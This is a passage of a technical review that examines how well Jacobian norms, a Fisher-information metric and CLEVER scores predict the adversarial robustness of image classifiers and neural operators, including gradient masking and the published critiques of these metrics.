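The clean and attacked accuracies may belong to different networks. For CIFAR-10, they appear in separate tables, and the clean figures are typical of ordinary training. If Hosseini and colleagues measured clean accuracy before adding the Jacobian penalty, the penalised networks could be much less accurate on clean images without this showing in the results.

The attacks may also have been weaker than stated. Programmers often normalise images by dividing the colour values by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. An attack limited to 8/255 after this step would change the original image by at most about 2/255. The paper doesn't show that this happened, but the stated budgets look doubtful in one place. FGSM at 2/255 supposedly lowers DSRNA-Jacobian's accuracy from 97.50% to 68.92%, while AutoAttack, with four times the budget, lowers it by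 only another ten points. RobNet-free shows nearly the same pattern despite its adversarial training, so Hosseini and colleagues may have stated the wrong budget for FGSM.

Misleading gradients seem a less likely explanation, because AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square attack, gives results within half a point of PGD's. This assumes AutoAttack was run correctly, and the published figures come from Hosseini and colleagues' own tests. Croce and colleagues' list contains no DSRNA network. It is still unclear whether one network has both 97.50% clean accuracy and 59% robust accuracy, but an independent attack on the trained weights could answer this.

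### Searches with other robustness scores

*A³D* (2022) comes closest to a separate test of the idea. It guided several search methods by either a Jacobian value or accuracy under FGSM, then attacked the resulting CIFAR-10 networks. A search guided by FGSM accuracy did best. This is mild evidence against using the Jacobian to guide a search, since FGSM takes about as few passes through the network as a one-projection estimate of the Jacobian norm. But FGSM was also one of the four test attacks, and the other three took only seven steps each, so the test may have favoured networks that resist weak attacks.

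*Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022) argues that robustness concerns whether predictions stay correct when the input changes, so both DSRNA metrics measure it only indirectly. It makes the same objection to the Lipschitz constant and the shape of the loss around each image, which other searches use. The objection is fair, but measuring robustness directly requires running attacks during the search.

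Later work has made it easier to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023) trains its architectures both normally and with seven-step PGD, but it tests the normally trained networks only with FGSM and uses 20-step PGD only on the adversarially trained ones. According to *HERCULES* (2026), researchers have released a standard benchmark of clean and robust accuracy for adversarially trained networks from NAS-Bench-201, a fixed catalogue of small designs. DSRNA's cells come from a different search space, so researchers can't use the benchmark to check their reported accuracy, but they could use it to test whether designs with small Jacobian norms remain more robust than others after adversarial training.

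## How well Jacobian norms rank networks against real attacks

A Jacobian norm is useful for choosing between networks only if it ranks them in roughly the same order as strong attacks do. The training experiments provide little evidence about whether it does, because they mostly compared networks with the same architecture. Networks with different architectures can differ in their margins, curvature and logit scale as well as their gradients.

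Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlations are common measures of how well two rankings agree, and both run from −1 to 1. Kendall's is the share of network pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, so a value of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of pairs. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the networks' positions in the two rankings. The two measures usually give different values for the same data, so a Kendall coefficient shouldn't be compared directly with a Spearman one.

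### A test on 6,466 designs

Jung and colleagues tested the Frobenius norm on every distinct design in NAS-Bench-201. Each design is a cell with six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, the identity or zero. This gives 15,625 combinations, but many are equivalent, which leaves 6,466 distinct designs. The benchmark's creators trained all of them in the same way, without adversarial images.

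The designs differ a lot in robustness, even at equal size. For example, 408 of them have exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, and therefore the same number of parameters. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all the attacks and budgets, ranges from 21% to 40%.

Jung and colleagues averaged each network's Jacobian norm over ten batches of 256 images, with random and with trained weights, on both training and test images. They calculated Kendall's correlation between the norm and the accuracy under FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square, separately for each budget from 0.1/255 to 8/255 in the infinity-norm.

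The norm ranked the networks well for FGSM, and for the other attacks at small budgets. The agreement broke down as the budget grew, most of all for APGD. Jung and colleagues give no correlation coefficients in their text, so it is hard to say how strong the agreement was. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since 6,466 networks make about 21 million pairs. The researchers conclude that the norm is a good first approach but should be used with caution at larger perturbations.

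The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian behaved much like the Jacobian norm in tests. This is a little surprising, because curvature should matter more as the attack budget grows. But second derivatives at the image don't capture the jumps in slope of a ReLU network, so the result doesn't rule out curvature as a cause of the breakdown.

### What else could produce this pattern

Near-zero accuracies probably explain some of the breakdown. Networks trained without adversarial images have almost no accuracy left under a strong attack at 8/255. If one network still classifies 3 of 10,000 test images correctly and another classifies 5, their order depends on two images, and no measure could predict it. A network whose cells contain only zero operations can even rank above an accurate network that falls to 0%, because it gives every image the same label and so scores 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack.

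The bound also uses the Frobenius norm, which suits 2-norm attacks, while all four attacks used the infinity-norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the 1-norm and 2-norm of the loss gradient were almost proportional, but they compared networks with the same architecture. In NAS-Bench-201, designs with a lot of average pooling may spread their sensitivity over the pixels differently from designs with none. The mismatch could weaken the bound's agreement with the attacks at every budget, but it can't explain why the agreement gets worse as the budget grows, because the bound ranks the networks in the same order at every budget, whichever norm it uses.

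The good agreement at small budgets is also weaker evidence for Jacobian norms than it looks. At a budget of 0.1/255, an attack changes few predicted labels, so robust accuracy is nearly the same as clean accuracy. A measure that tracked only clean accuracy would therefore rank networks well at this budget.

Clean accuracy shows the same pattern across attacks. In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) calculated Spearman correlations from Jung and colleagues' CIFAR-10 data. At a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy correlated at 0.891 with accuracy under FGSM but only 0.322 with accuracy under PGD. The Jacobian norm may therefore correlate with accuracy under FGSM partly because both correlate with clean accuracy. Jung and colleagues did not rank the networks by attack success rate or compare only networks with similar clean accuracy, either of which would separate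 the norm's relationship with robustness from its relationship with clean accuracy.

Jung and colleagues compared how the same designs ranked by robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken version of ImageNet. Under FGSM, the rankings on different datasets agreed to some extent. Under the other attacks, the correlation was close to zero or negative. In this catalogue, a design's robustness to strong attacks therefore depended on the dataset. This makes robustness look harder to predict with any measure, and a score based on the design alone could not predict it on all three datasets.

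### FGSM as a yardstick

An FGSM attack takes about as much computation as a one-projection estimate of the Jacobian norm, so the norm is worth using only if it predicts strong attacks better than FGSM does. Jung and colleagues' architecture searches show how well FGSM does. Each of their four search methods could look up 300 networks in a catalogue, guided by either clean accuracy or accuracy under FGSM at 1/255. The table shows the results of the best method, local search, averaged over 100 runs. All attacks have a perturbation limit of 1/255. The last row gives the highest value in the catalogue for each column, and these values come from different networks.

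| Search guided by | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 69.59% |
| FGSM accuracy | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 69.47% |
| Best in the catalogue | 94.68% | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% | 73.61% |

The search itself worked, since it came within 0.14 points of the best possible FGSM accuracy. But the networks it found had only 23.18% accuracy under APGD, when another network in the catalogue had 54.02%. Searching by FGSM accuracy closed about 40% of the gap to the best network under PGD, 13% under APGD and none under Square. (Jung and colleagues write that robustness to all attacks improved, but for local search the Square figure fell slightly.)

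Near-zero accuracies can't fully explain why first-order measures fail. At a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, accuracies under APGD are still well above zero and vary widely. Yet for the networks that the searches found, one gradient step leaves accuracy at 64% to 69%, while APGD lowers it to around 20%. The gradient at the image is therefore a poor guide to the worst perturbation even at this small budget.

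The large gap between PGD and APGD at the same budget is odd, and may come from how Jung and colleagues ran PGD. Their formula moves each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, which is a weaker attack because that class is harder to reach than any wrong class. But a later paper from the same group gives the ordinary formula for the same data, so it is unclear which version they used.

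Wu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.487 between FGSM and PGD accuracy at 8/255. A Jacobian norm would have to correlate more strongly with PGD accuracy to be a better predictor than FGSM. Jung and colleagues ran no search guided by the norm, so we can't compare one directly with the FGSM search. But the norm agreed with FGSM and disagreed with APGD, which suggests that a search guided by it would make similar mistakes to the FGSM search.

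### Predicting robustness before training

Some measures are meant to predict how a network design will perform from its random initial weights, without training it. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested 15 of these measures on the same 6,466 designs. The measures include the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the number of parameters, and several estimates of how easily a network can learn.

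They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on all 15 scores for 80% of the networks. It then predicted the accuracies of the other 20%. They measured its success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. They then repeated the test with only the score that the forest had relied on most. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with attacks at 1/255.

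| Accuracy to predict | R² with all 15 scores | R² with the most important score | Most important score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 | jacov |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 | snip |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 | jacov |
| APGD | 0.66 | 0.002 | jacov |
| Square | 0.75 | 0.16 | snip |

This table does not show how well Jacobian norms rank networks, because neither of its scores measures the size of the Jacobian. Jacov, short for Jacobian covariance, measures how strongly a network's gradients at different images in a batch correlate with one another. The idea is that a network that responds differently to different images can distinguish them more easily. Multiplying every gradient by ten would make the Jacobian norm ten times as large but leave the correlations, and therefore jacov, unchanged. The other score, snip, estimates how much the loss would change if some of the weights were removed.

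Lukasik and colleagues report that "Jacobian-based" scores were generally the most informative, but this group includes the Frobenius norm, the norm of the gradient with respect to the weights, jacov, and a score that counts which ReLU units are active. They single out the ReLU score, jacov, and simple measures of size such as the number of parameters for the highest rank correlations, but not the Frobenius norm. They plot the correlations without their signs, so a score that ranked the networks backwards would look as good as one that ranked them correctly.

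Despite the value of 0.002, jacov may still be related to robustness under APGD. A random forest given only one score can fit the noise in its training examples, which is how it reached −0.31 for PGD, worse than predicting the average. A rank correlation would be a fairer test of a single score. The result also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet16-120, a set of ImageNet photographs from 120 classes shrunk to 16 pixels per side, jacov alone reached 0.64 for APGD.

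The R² of 0.66 with all 15 scores shows that untrained networks contain information about their robustness after training. But the prediction takes a lot of compute, because the forest learned from more than 5,000 networks that had to be trained and attacked first. Its errors might also be much larger on designs from another catalogue.

### Networks trained on adversarial images

All the results so far come from networks without adversarial training, which people who need a robust network would normally use. Wu and colleagues therefore retrained all 6,466 designs on images attacked with seven steps of PGD at 8/255. They trained each design three times on each of three datasets, which took about 107,000 GPU hours, and released the results as a benchmark called NAS-RobBench-201.

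After adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 networks ranked almost the same by clean accuracy as by accuracy under PGD at 8/255, with a Spearman correlation of 0.985. PGD accuracy after adversarial training also correlated strongly with the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained copies of the networks (0.970), but much less with the PGD accuracy of those copies (0.382). Attacking an ordinarily trained network is therefore a poor way to predict which design will be most robust after adversarial training, and the same may be true of measuring that network's Jacobian norm.

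A Jacobian norm can add little to clean accuracy when choosing a design from this catalogue, because even a perfect proxy for robustness could improve PGD accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Local search guided only by clean accuracy found networks with 47.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Search guided by PGD accuracy itself reached 48.1%, and the design with the best average robustness in the catalogue has 48.2%.

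The correlation of 0.985 is high partly because the benchmark includes many designs that can barely learn, and these have low accuracy with or without an attack. Wu and colleagues note that the two rankings differ more among the best designs. A Jacobian norm might still help to choose among those designs, or among networks that differ in their training method, which this benchmark holds fixed.

### The Fisher information metric

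The Jacobian norm ignores how confident a network is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose a measure that takes confidence into account. It starts from the gradient of each class's log-probability, g_k, and combines these gradients into a D-by-D matrix:

F(x) = Σ_k p_k · g_k g_kᵀ

Here p_k is the predicted probability of class k. For a small perturbation δ, ½·δᵀFδ approximates the KL divergence between the predictions at x and x + δ, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The largest eigenvalue of F therefore measures the most that a small perturbation of a given 2-norm can change the predictions.

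With two classes, this eigenvalue is p_1·p_2·‖J_1 − J_2‖_2². In the earlier example with rows (3, −4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), the squared length of the difference is 31. The eigenvalue is 0.09 × 31 = 2.79 when the correct class has probability 0.9, and falls to about 0.031 when that probability is 0.999.

This 90-fold drop suggests that an attacker would need a perturbation about 9.5 times as large, since the KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation. The true distance to the decision boundary rises only by a factor of 3.1, as does the logit gap. The Fisher metric contains some information about margins, but it exaggerates the benefit of confidence.

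A small Jacobian guarantees a small Fisher eigenvalue, because the eigenvalue is at most 2·max_k p_k(1 − p_k) times the squared spectral norm of J. Zhang and colleagues' theorem is false because it omits the factor of 2. If two classes are equally likely and the rows of the Jacobian are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the eigenvalue is 1, but their formula gives a limit of 0.5. The softmax bound in their appendix includes the factor of 2.

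The metric was tested on four CIFAR-10 networks, including a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. The table gives the success rates of two 20-step attacks with a budget of 8/255. It also gives two averages over images, the mean eigenvalue, which should be small for a robust network, and the mean of the eigenvalue's reciprocal, which should be large.

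| Network | C&W success | PGD success | Mean eigenvalue | Mean reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 54.55% | 94.81% | 2.18 | 5.16 |
| ResNet18 | 22.97% | 89.19% | 0.77 | 124.61 |
| ViT-B-16 (transformer) | 39.39% | 96.97% | 0.61 | 77.36 |
| VGG16 | 14.29% | 55.95% | 0.09 | 97,685.6 |

The mean reciprocal ranks the networks in the same order as C&W. The mean eigenvalue gives that order with the ResNet and the transformer swapped, so its Kendall correlation with C&W is 0.67. Its correlation with PGD is only 0.33, because it ranks the transformer second most robust, while PGD fools the transformer most often. An estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, which uses gradients without the probabilities, gives the same order as the mean eigenvalue. Including the probabilities therefore changed the ranking only when Zhang and colleagues averaged the reciprocals.

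Four networks are too few to support the claimed "strong correlation". Four items have only 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match C&W perfectly one time in 24. The success rates are also uncertain. All eight equal simple fractions such as 42/77 and 66/74, which suggests they come from about 100 images per network rather than the 500 the paper mentions. With so few images, the difference between 94.81% and 96.97% could easily be chance.

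Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had been trained against C&W attacks. But they present their metric as independent of any attack, so it should also work for attacks not used in training. In a separate comparison, training a ResNet18 on C&W attacks reduced the mean eigenvalue by 66% and C&W success by 68%. PGD success fell by only 13%, to 86.67%, so the metric looks accurate for C&W but not for PGD.

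Another weakness of the mean reciprocal is that a few very confident predictions can dominate it. An image with an eigenvalue of 0.0001 contributes 10,000 to the sum. This is probably why VGG16's value is nearly 800 times the next-highest value, although PGD still fools VGG16 more than half the time.

The mean eigenvalue ranks networks even less well across datasets. For ResNet18, it is 5.95 on a set of medical images, 1.11 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CIFAR-100. C&W succeeded least often against the medical classifier, 37% of the time compared with 95% on ImageNet and 62% on CIFAR-100, although the mean eigenvalue implies that this classifier should be by far the easiest to fool. The mean reciprocal again gives the same order as C&W.

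Zhang and colleagues also derive a theoretical ranking of architectures by multiplying bounds on each layer's sensitivity. The transformer ranks first, followed by ResNet18, VGG16 and DenseNet121. They call the ranking largely consistent with their experiments, but its Kendall correlation with the C&W results is zero, mainly because VGG16 was the most robust.

The metric doesn't save computation either. On CIFAR-100, it took 3.2 times as long as PGD for a ResNet18 and 1.3 times as long for the transformer. This fits the earlier count of passes, since the method needs one gradient per class. Zhang and colleagues accept the extra time because they see the metric as a way to diagnose why a network is vulnerable.

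One transformer among four networks is very little evidence about vision transformers in general. There appears to be no published test that ranks several language models by a Jacobian norm and compares the ranking with the success of real attacks. Such a test would also be harder to design, because an attacker usually changes the words of a prompt, and swapping one word for another is not a small step in any norm. The first-order bound applies more naturally to changes in the vectors that represent the words inside the model.

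### Neural operators

Margins complicate every comparison on classifiers because the output can change a lot without changing the label. Neural operators, which are networks used in place of physics simulations, have no labels, and any error in their output is itself the harm. Jacobian norms might therefore predict attacks on them more reliably.

But Sun (2026) points out in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* that the network's own Jacobian is the wrong one to measure here, because the correct answer usually changes when the inputs to a physical system change. A network that reproduced a sensitive system perfectly would have a large Jacobian and no error. Sun therefore subtracts the Jacobian of the numerical solver, the slower program that supplies the correct answers, from the network's. The result, J_E, describes how the network's error changes with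 the input.

Even the size of J_E isn't enough, because the direction of the existing error matters as well. If e is the error at x, then to first order in the error itself, the squared error after a perturbation δ is

½·‖e + J_E·δ‖² = ½·‖e‖² + (J_Eᵀe)·δ + ½·‖J_E·δ‖²

For small perturbations, the middle term contributes the largest change. Under a 2-norm budget of ε, it can add at most ε·‖J_Eᵀe‖_2. The spectral norm of J_E limits only the last term.

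Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, the Jacobian J_E is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and the current error is (0, 1). The spectral norm is 10, which comes from the first input. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, changing the first input adds 0.005 to half the squared error, while changing the second adds about 0.010. With a budget of 0.1, changing the first adds 0.5 and changing the second adds about 0.105. The input that determines the spectral norm is therefore the more damaging one to change only at the larger budget.

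Sun compared both measures with real attacks on two problems. One was Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow in one dimension, and the other was Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material. For each, Sun trained several versions of a network, one in the ordinary way and the others on different kinds of perturbed input, and measured how much an attack raised the error. Ranking the versions by their published averages gives these Spearman correlations with the damage done by the attack:

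| Problem | Versions | Spectral norm of J_E | ‖J_Eᵀe‖_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | 6 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Darcy flow | 7 | −0.32 | 0.75 |

For Darcy flow, the ordinarily trained network has the smallest spectral norm but suffers the most damage from attacks. The network trained on attacks that used the solver's gradients suffers the least, even though its spectral norm is the largest, almost twice that of the ordinarily trained network. The other five networks rank in nearly the same order by spectral norm and by damage, so the negative correlation depends on these two networks.

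The Darcy comparison is also an imperfect test of a local measure, because the attacker makes large changes. The material has only two possible values at each point, and the attacker flips points from one to the other. Sun also averaged the damage over 2,500 inputs but the two Jacobian measures over only 25.

Sun's preferred measure, J_Eᵀe, is the gradient of a squared-error loss, so it can miss sensitivity, much as a loss gradient can when a classifier is confident. If the network is exactly right at some input, e is zero and so is the measure, however quickly the error would grow nearby. The measure also requires a solver that can supply gradients, and computing these takes a lot of time and memory for problems with many time steps.

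## When small gradients give a false sense of robustness

Margins and curvature can make the Jacobian norm rank networks wrongly, and the norm can even be zero for a network that is very easy to fool. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients at the data are small or useless even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. Masking defeats attacks that follow gradients and makes any measure calculated from gradients misleading. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), designers may cause it intentionally or by accident.

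### A staircase has no slope

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, illustrates masking with a function that rounds a number up to the next multiple of 1/c:

h(x) = ceil(c·x)/c

With c = 255, h(x) is always within 1/255 of x, so rounding an image's colour values this way hardly changes the image. But h is a step function, so its derivative is zero on every step and doesn't exist at the jumps.

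Suppose a network with one input computes f(x) = 100·h(x), where h rounds its input. When x goes from 0.5 to 0.51, the output rises from 50.2 to 51.4. This change of about 1.2 is slightly more than the 1.0 it would be without the rounding, but the first-order estimate of the change is zero for every perturbation budget. If a classifier rounds all its inputs like this, its Jacobian norm bound is zero at almost every image, as it would be if the classifier ignored the image.

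### Saturation

The softmax can also hide sensitivity. The probability p of a class changes with that class's logit at a rate of p(1 − p), which vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1, as *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out. With two classes, the rows of the Jacobian of the probabilities are p_1·p_2·(J_1 − J_2) and its negative. The table shows the effect of multiplying both logits by 10 in the earlier example, with rows (3, −4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1).

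| Quantity | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 2.2 | 22 |
| Mean 1-norm of the logits' rows | 5.5 | 55 |
| Mean 1-norm of the probabilities' rows | 0.81 | 0.000000026 |
| Linearised distance to the boundary | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Scaling the logits reduces the Jacobian norm of the probabilities by a factor of about 31 million, even though it doesn't change any predicted label. The loss gradient shrinks in the same way. If the logit gap exceeds roughly 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, and the computed gradient is exactly zero.

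Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated, works largely by making gradients small. The designer divides the logits by a temperature T, for example 30, during training and removes the division when the network is in use (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The network compensates by learning logits that are larger in proportion to T (*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, 2019). *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that dividing the logits by T again restores the gradients, and concludes that the distilled network is no more secure than an ordinary one.

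Softmax saturation can't make the Jacobian norm bound too small, because the bound uses logits. Distillation would instead make the bound too pessimistic, since larger logits have larger gradients. But units inside the network can also saturate, and this does shrink the Jacobian of the logits. For example, a sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, has a slope of only 0.000045 at an input of 10.

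### Defences that relied on masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed robustness even against attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. New attacks defeated six of these completely, leaving at most 9% accuracy, and the seventh partially, leaving 55%. PGD training, which did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

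Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients, which affect the Jacobian norm differently:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. The norm can be zero, as with the staircase.
- Stochastic gradients come from networks that randomise themselves or their inputs. A single Jacobian describes only one random draw.
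- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very deep computations. The norm is far too small if the gradients vanish and far too large if they explode.

Training alone can also cause gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) cites an earlier explanation that adversarial training with a single-step attack can lead to a solution where the loss is no longer approximately linear. A gradient penalty might fail similarly, since it could flatten the network at the training images and leave it steep around them.

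### CLEVER: sampling gradients around the image

CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, uses gradients from a region instead of a single point. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, which divides a logit gap by the largest gradient in a ball around the image. They estimate this largest gradient from samples. For a predicted class c and a rival class j, the method works as follows:

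1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R = 5 around the image.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of f_c − f_j and take its dual norm.
3. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 norms.
4. Repeat this for 500 batches to get 500 maxima.
5. Fit an extreme-value distribution to the maxima and read off its upper limit, a.
6. Divide the logit gap at the original image by a. The result is the score, capped at R.

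For an attack that may aim at any class, the score is the smallest one over all rivals.

Step 5 tries to correct for the fact that a sample usually misses the true maximum. Extreme value theory says that the maxima of large batches, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of distributions, if they settle at all. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper limit. The probability that a maximum is at most y is

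G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 otherwise

where b and c here are the scale and shape of the distribution. If the logit gap is 2 and the fitted limit a is 100, the score is 0.02.

A statistical test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution for 93% to 100% of images, depending on the network and target. This result overstates the support for the distribution, because the test rejects too rarely when the distribution's parameters are estimated from the same data. The theory also fits ReLU networks imperfectly. Weng and colleagues show that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, so a large enough batch would contain the largest one.

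The choice of radius matters more. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so when CLEVER samples a 2-norm ball of radius 5 around a CIFAR-10 image, practically every point is almost exactly 5 away from the image. That is about three times the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. CLEVER avoids relying on the gradient at the image, but with this radius it hardly samples the region where attacks succeed.

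CLEVER also takes far more computation than the Jacobian norm. It computes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class, which takes about a million passes through the network. PGD with 40 steps takes 81. For ResNet-50, 500 batches take about 42 minutes on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually suffice, which would take four to eight minutes.

### How CLEVER scores compare with attacks

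Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the perturbations found by C&W and iterated FGSM on eleven networks. The table gives average 2-norm distances for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen class. "Bounded ReLU" is a proposed defence that caps the output of each unit.

| Dataset | Network | C&W distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer | 1.833 | 1.432 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 |
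| MNIST | Convolutional, distilled | 2.240 | 1.340 |
| MNIST | Convolutional, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| CIFAR-10 | One hidden layer | 0.673 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, distilled | 0.624 | 0.307 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, bounded ReLU | 0.303 | 0.103 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
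| ImageNet | MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |

Across all eleven networks, the Spearman correlation between the last two columns is 0.84, but much of this reflects differences between datasets. CLEVER ranks the CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as C&W does, but it ranks the ImageNet networks in the reverse order, though the ImageNet distances are close together. On MNIST, Kendall's correlation is −0.33.

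The bounded ReLU network on MNIST looks like a case of masking. The C&W attack succeeded with slightly smaller perturbations than on the ordinary convolutional network, yet the CLEVER score was more than twice as high. The score also exceeded the average size of those successful perturbations, so it can't be a valid lower bound for all of those images. A capped unit has a slope of zero above its cap, and many units may be saturated at the distant points that CLEVER samples. Weng and colleagues nevertheless read the higher score as evidence that the defence works on MNIST.

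Individual scores on ImageNet have the same kind of error. For Inception-v3, the score exceeded the 2-norm C&W distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, compared with at most 4% for the other two networks.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows how far off gradient estimates can be by comparing them with exact calculations on small networks. For networks trained to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, the largest gradient in a plain random sample was 42% below the true maximum. CLEVER's estimate was still 37% below it, so the extreme-value fit corrected little of the error. Dividing by a maximum that is 37% too small makes the estimated robustness radius 59% too large. On synthetic data, CLEVER overestimated the maximum by 28%, which is a safe error because it makes the radius too small.

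An inflated radius can still be smaller than the true distance, because the formula behind it is conservative. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) computed the exact smallest adversarial perturbation for two tiny MNIST networks. The average size of that perturbation in the infinity norm was 0.078 for one network and 0.068 for the other, while CLEVER gave 0.043 and 0.039.

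### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow objects that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its score is not itself a bound, and that it has the same weakness as the attacks it is supposed to replace. If a network rounds its inputs with a staircase function, every sampled gradient is zero and the score takes its maximum value.

The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. The staircase then has a finite maximum slope, but he can make the probability that a random point lands on a ramp as small as he likes. CLEVER's 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion colour values, so the ramps would have to take up much less than one part in 1.6 billion of each step for every sample to miss them.

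His more practical concern is numerical error. A computer can round the gradients of saturated units to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. A user with a good score therefore can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues reply that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids softmax saturation, and that random sampling is likely to escape masking confined to the area around an image. For operations such as the staircase, they borrow a technique from Athalye and colleagues. The forward pass applies the rounding, but the backward pass treats it as if it left the input unchanged. They argue that this is legitimate because CLEVER is for designers who know how their network works.

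The test used 100 ImageNet images, a 121-layer DenseNet, and two operations that mask gradients: reducing colour values from eight bits to three, and JPEG compression. The scores fell by 19% to 28%, so masking no longer made the network look more robust.

The reply addresses the staircase example but not the case where the user doesn't notice gradient masking. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER may work if the user knows about the masking and removes it. Using logits doesn't help with saturated units inside the network, and the bounded ReLU result suggests that random sampling isn't enough either.

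The same paper introduces a second-order score, which uses the gradient at the image and a sampled estimate of the largest curvature. On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth units, the second-order score was higher than the original score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random. On average, both scores were well below the C&W distances.

Later papers mostly treat CLEVER as a useful estimate. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes it as scalable and often tight but without a formal certificate. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found that CLEVER's average error was about −1% against a validated method. For one network, however, CLEVER gave an estimate of 127 at one stage of training and estimates below 4 at all the others, and the validated method confirmed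 that the estimate of 127 was wrong. *RDI* (2025) mistakenly lists CLEVER among methods with provable bounds. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) adapts the idea to predict how much computation attacks will need, and explicitly does not present its score as a certified radius.

### Checks for a misleading norm

The quickest check is to add noise about as large as the perturbation budget to the data and measure the Jacobian norm again. A sharp rise means that the images are on flat spots with steeper slopes around them. Some rise is normal, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients around their images were twice as large even at a tiny budget. Random noise can miss the steep directions, so measuring along the path of an attack is also useful. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020)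 reports larger first and second derivatives around adversarial examples than around natural images. This check can't detect a staircase function, because such a function is flat almost everywhere.

A gradient-free attack such as Square can detect both saturation and a staircase, the latter because the attack's steps are large enough to cross the jumps. If it fools the network more often than PGD does, the gradients are probably masked. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign, along with FGSM succeeding more often than PGD and random search finding adversarial inputs that gradient attacks miss. But a failed gradient-free attack is little evidence of robustness. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that one such attack failed against a network with random noise in its layers because the decision boundary kept moving. Averaging gradients over the noise, however, made PGD more effective.

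Raising the budget ε tests whether the attack works. Its success rate should increase with the budget and reach 100% when there is no limit. With an infinity-norm budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier can do better than giving them all one label. If a network still appears accurate at that budget, the attack is failing. A larger budget also tests the Jacobian norm bound, because the bound grows linearly with ε. If the average change in the logits rises above that line, the first-order approximation no longer holds.

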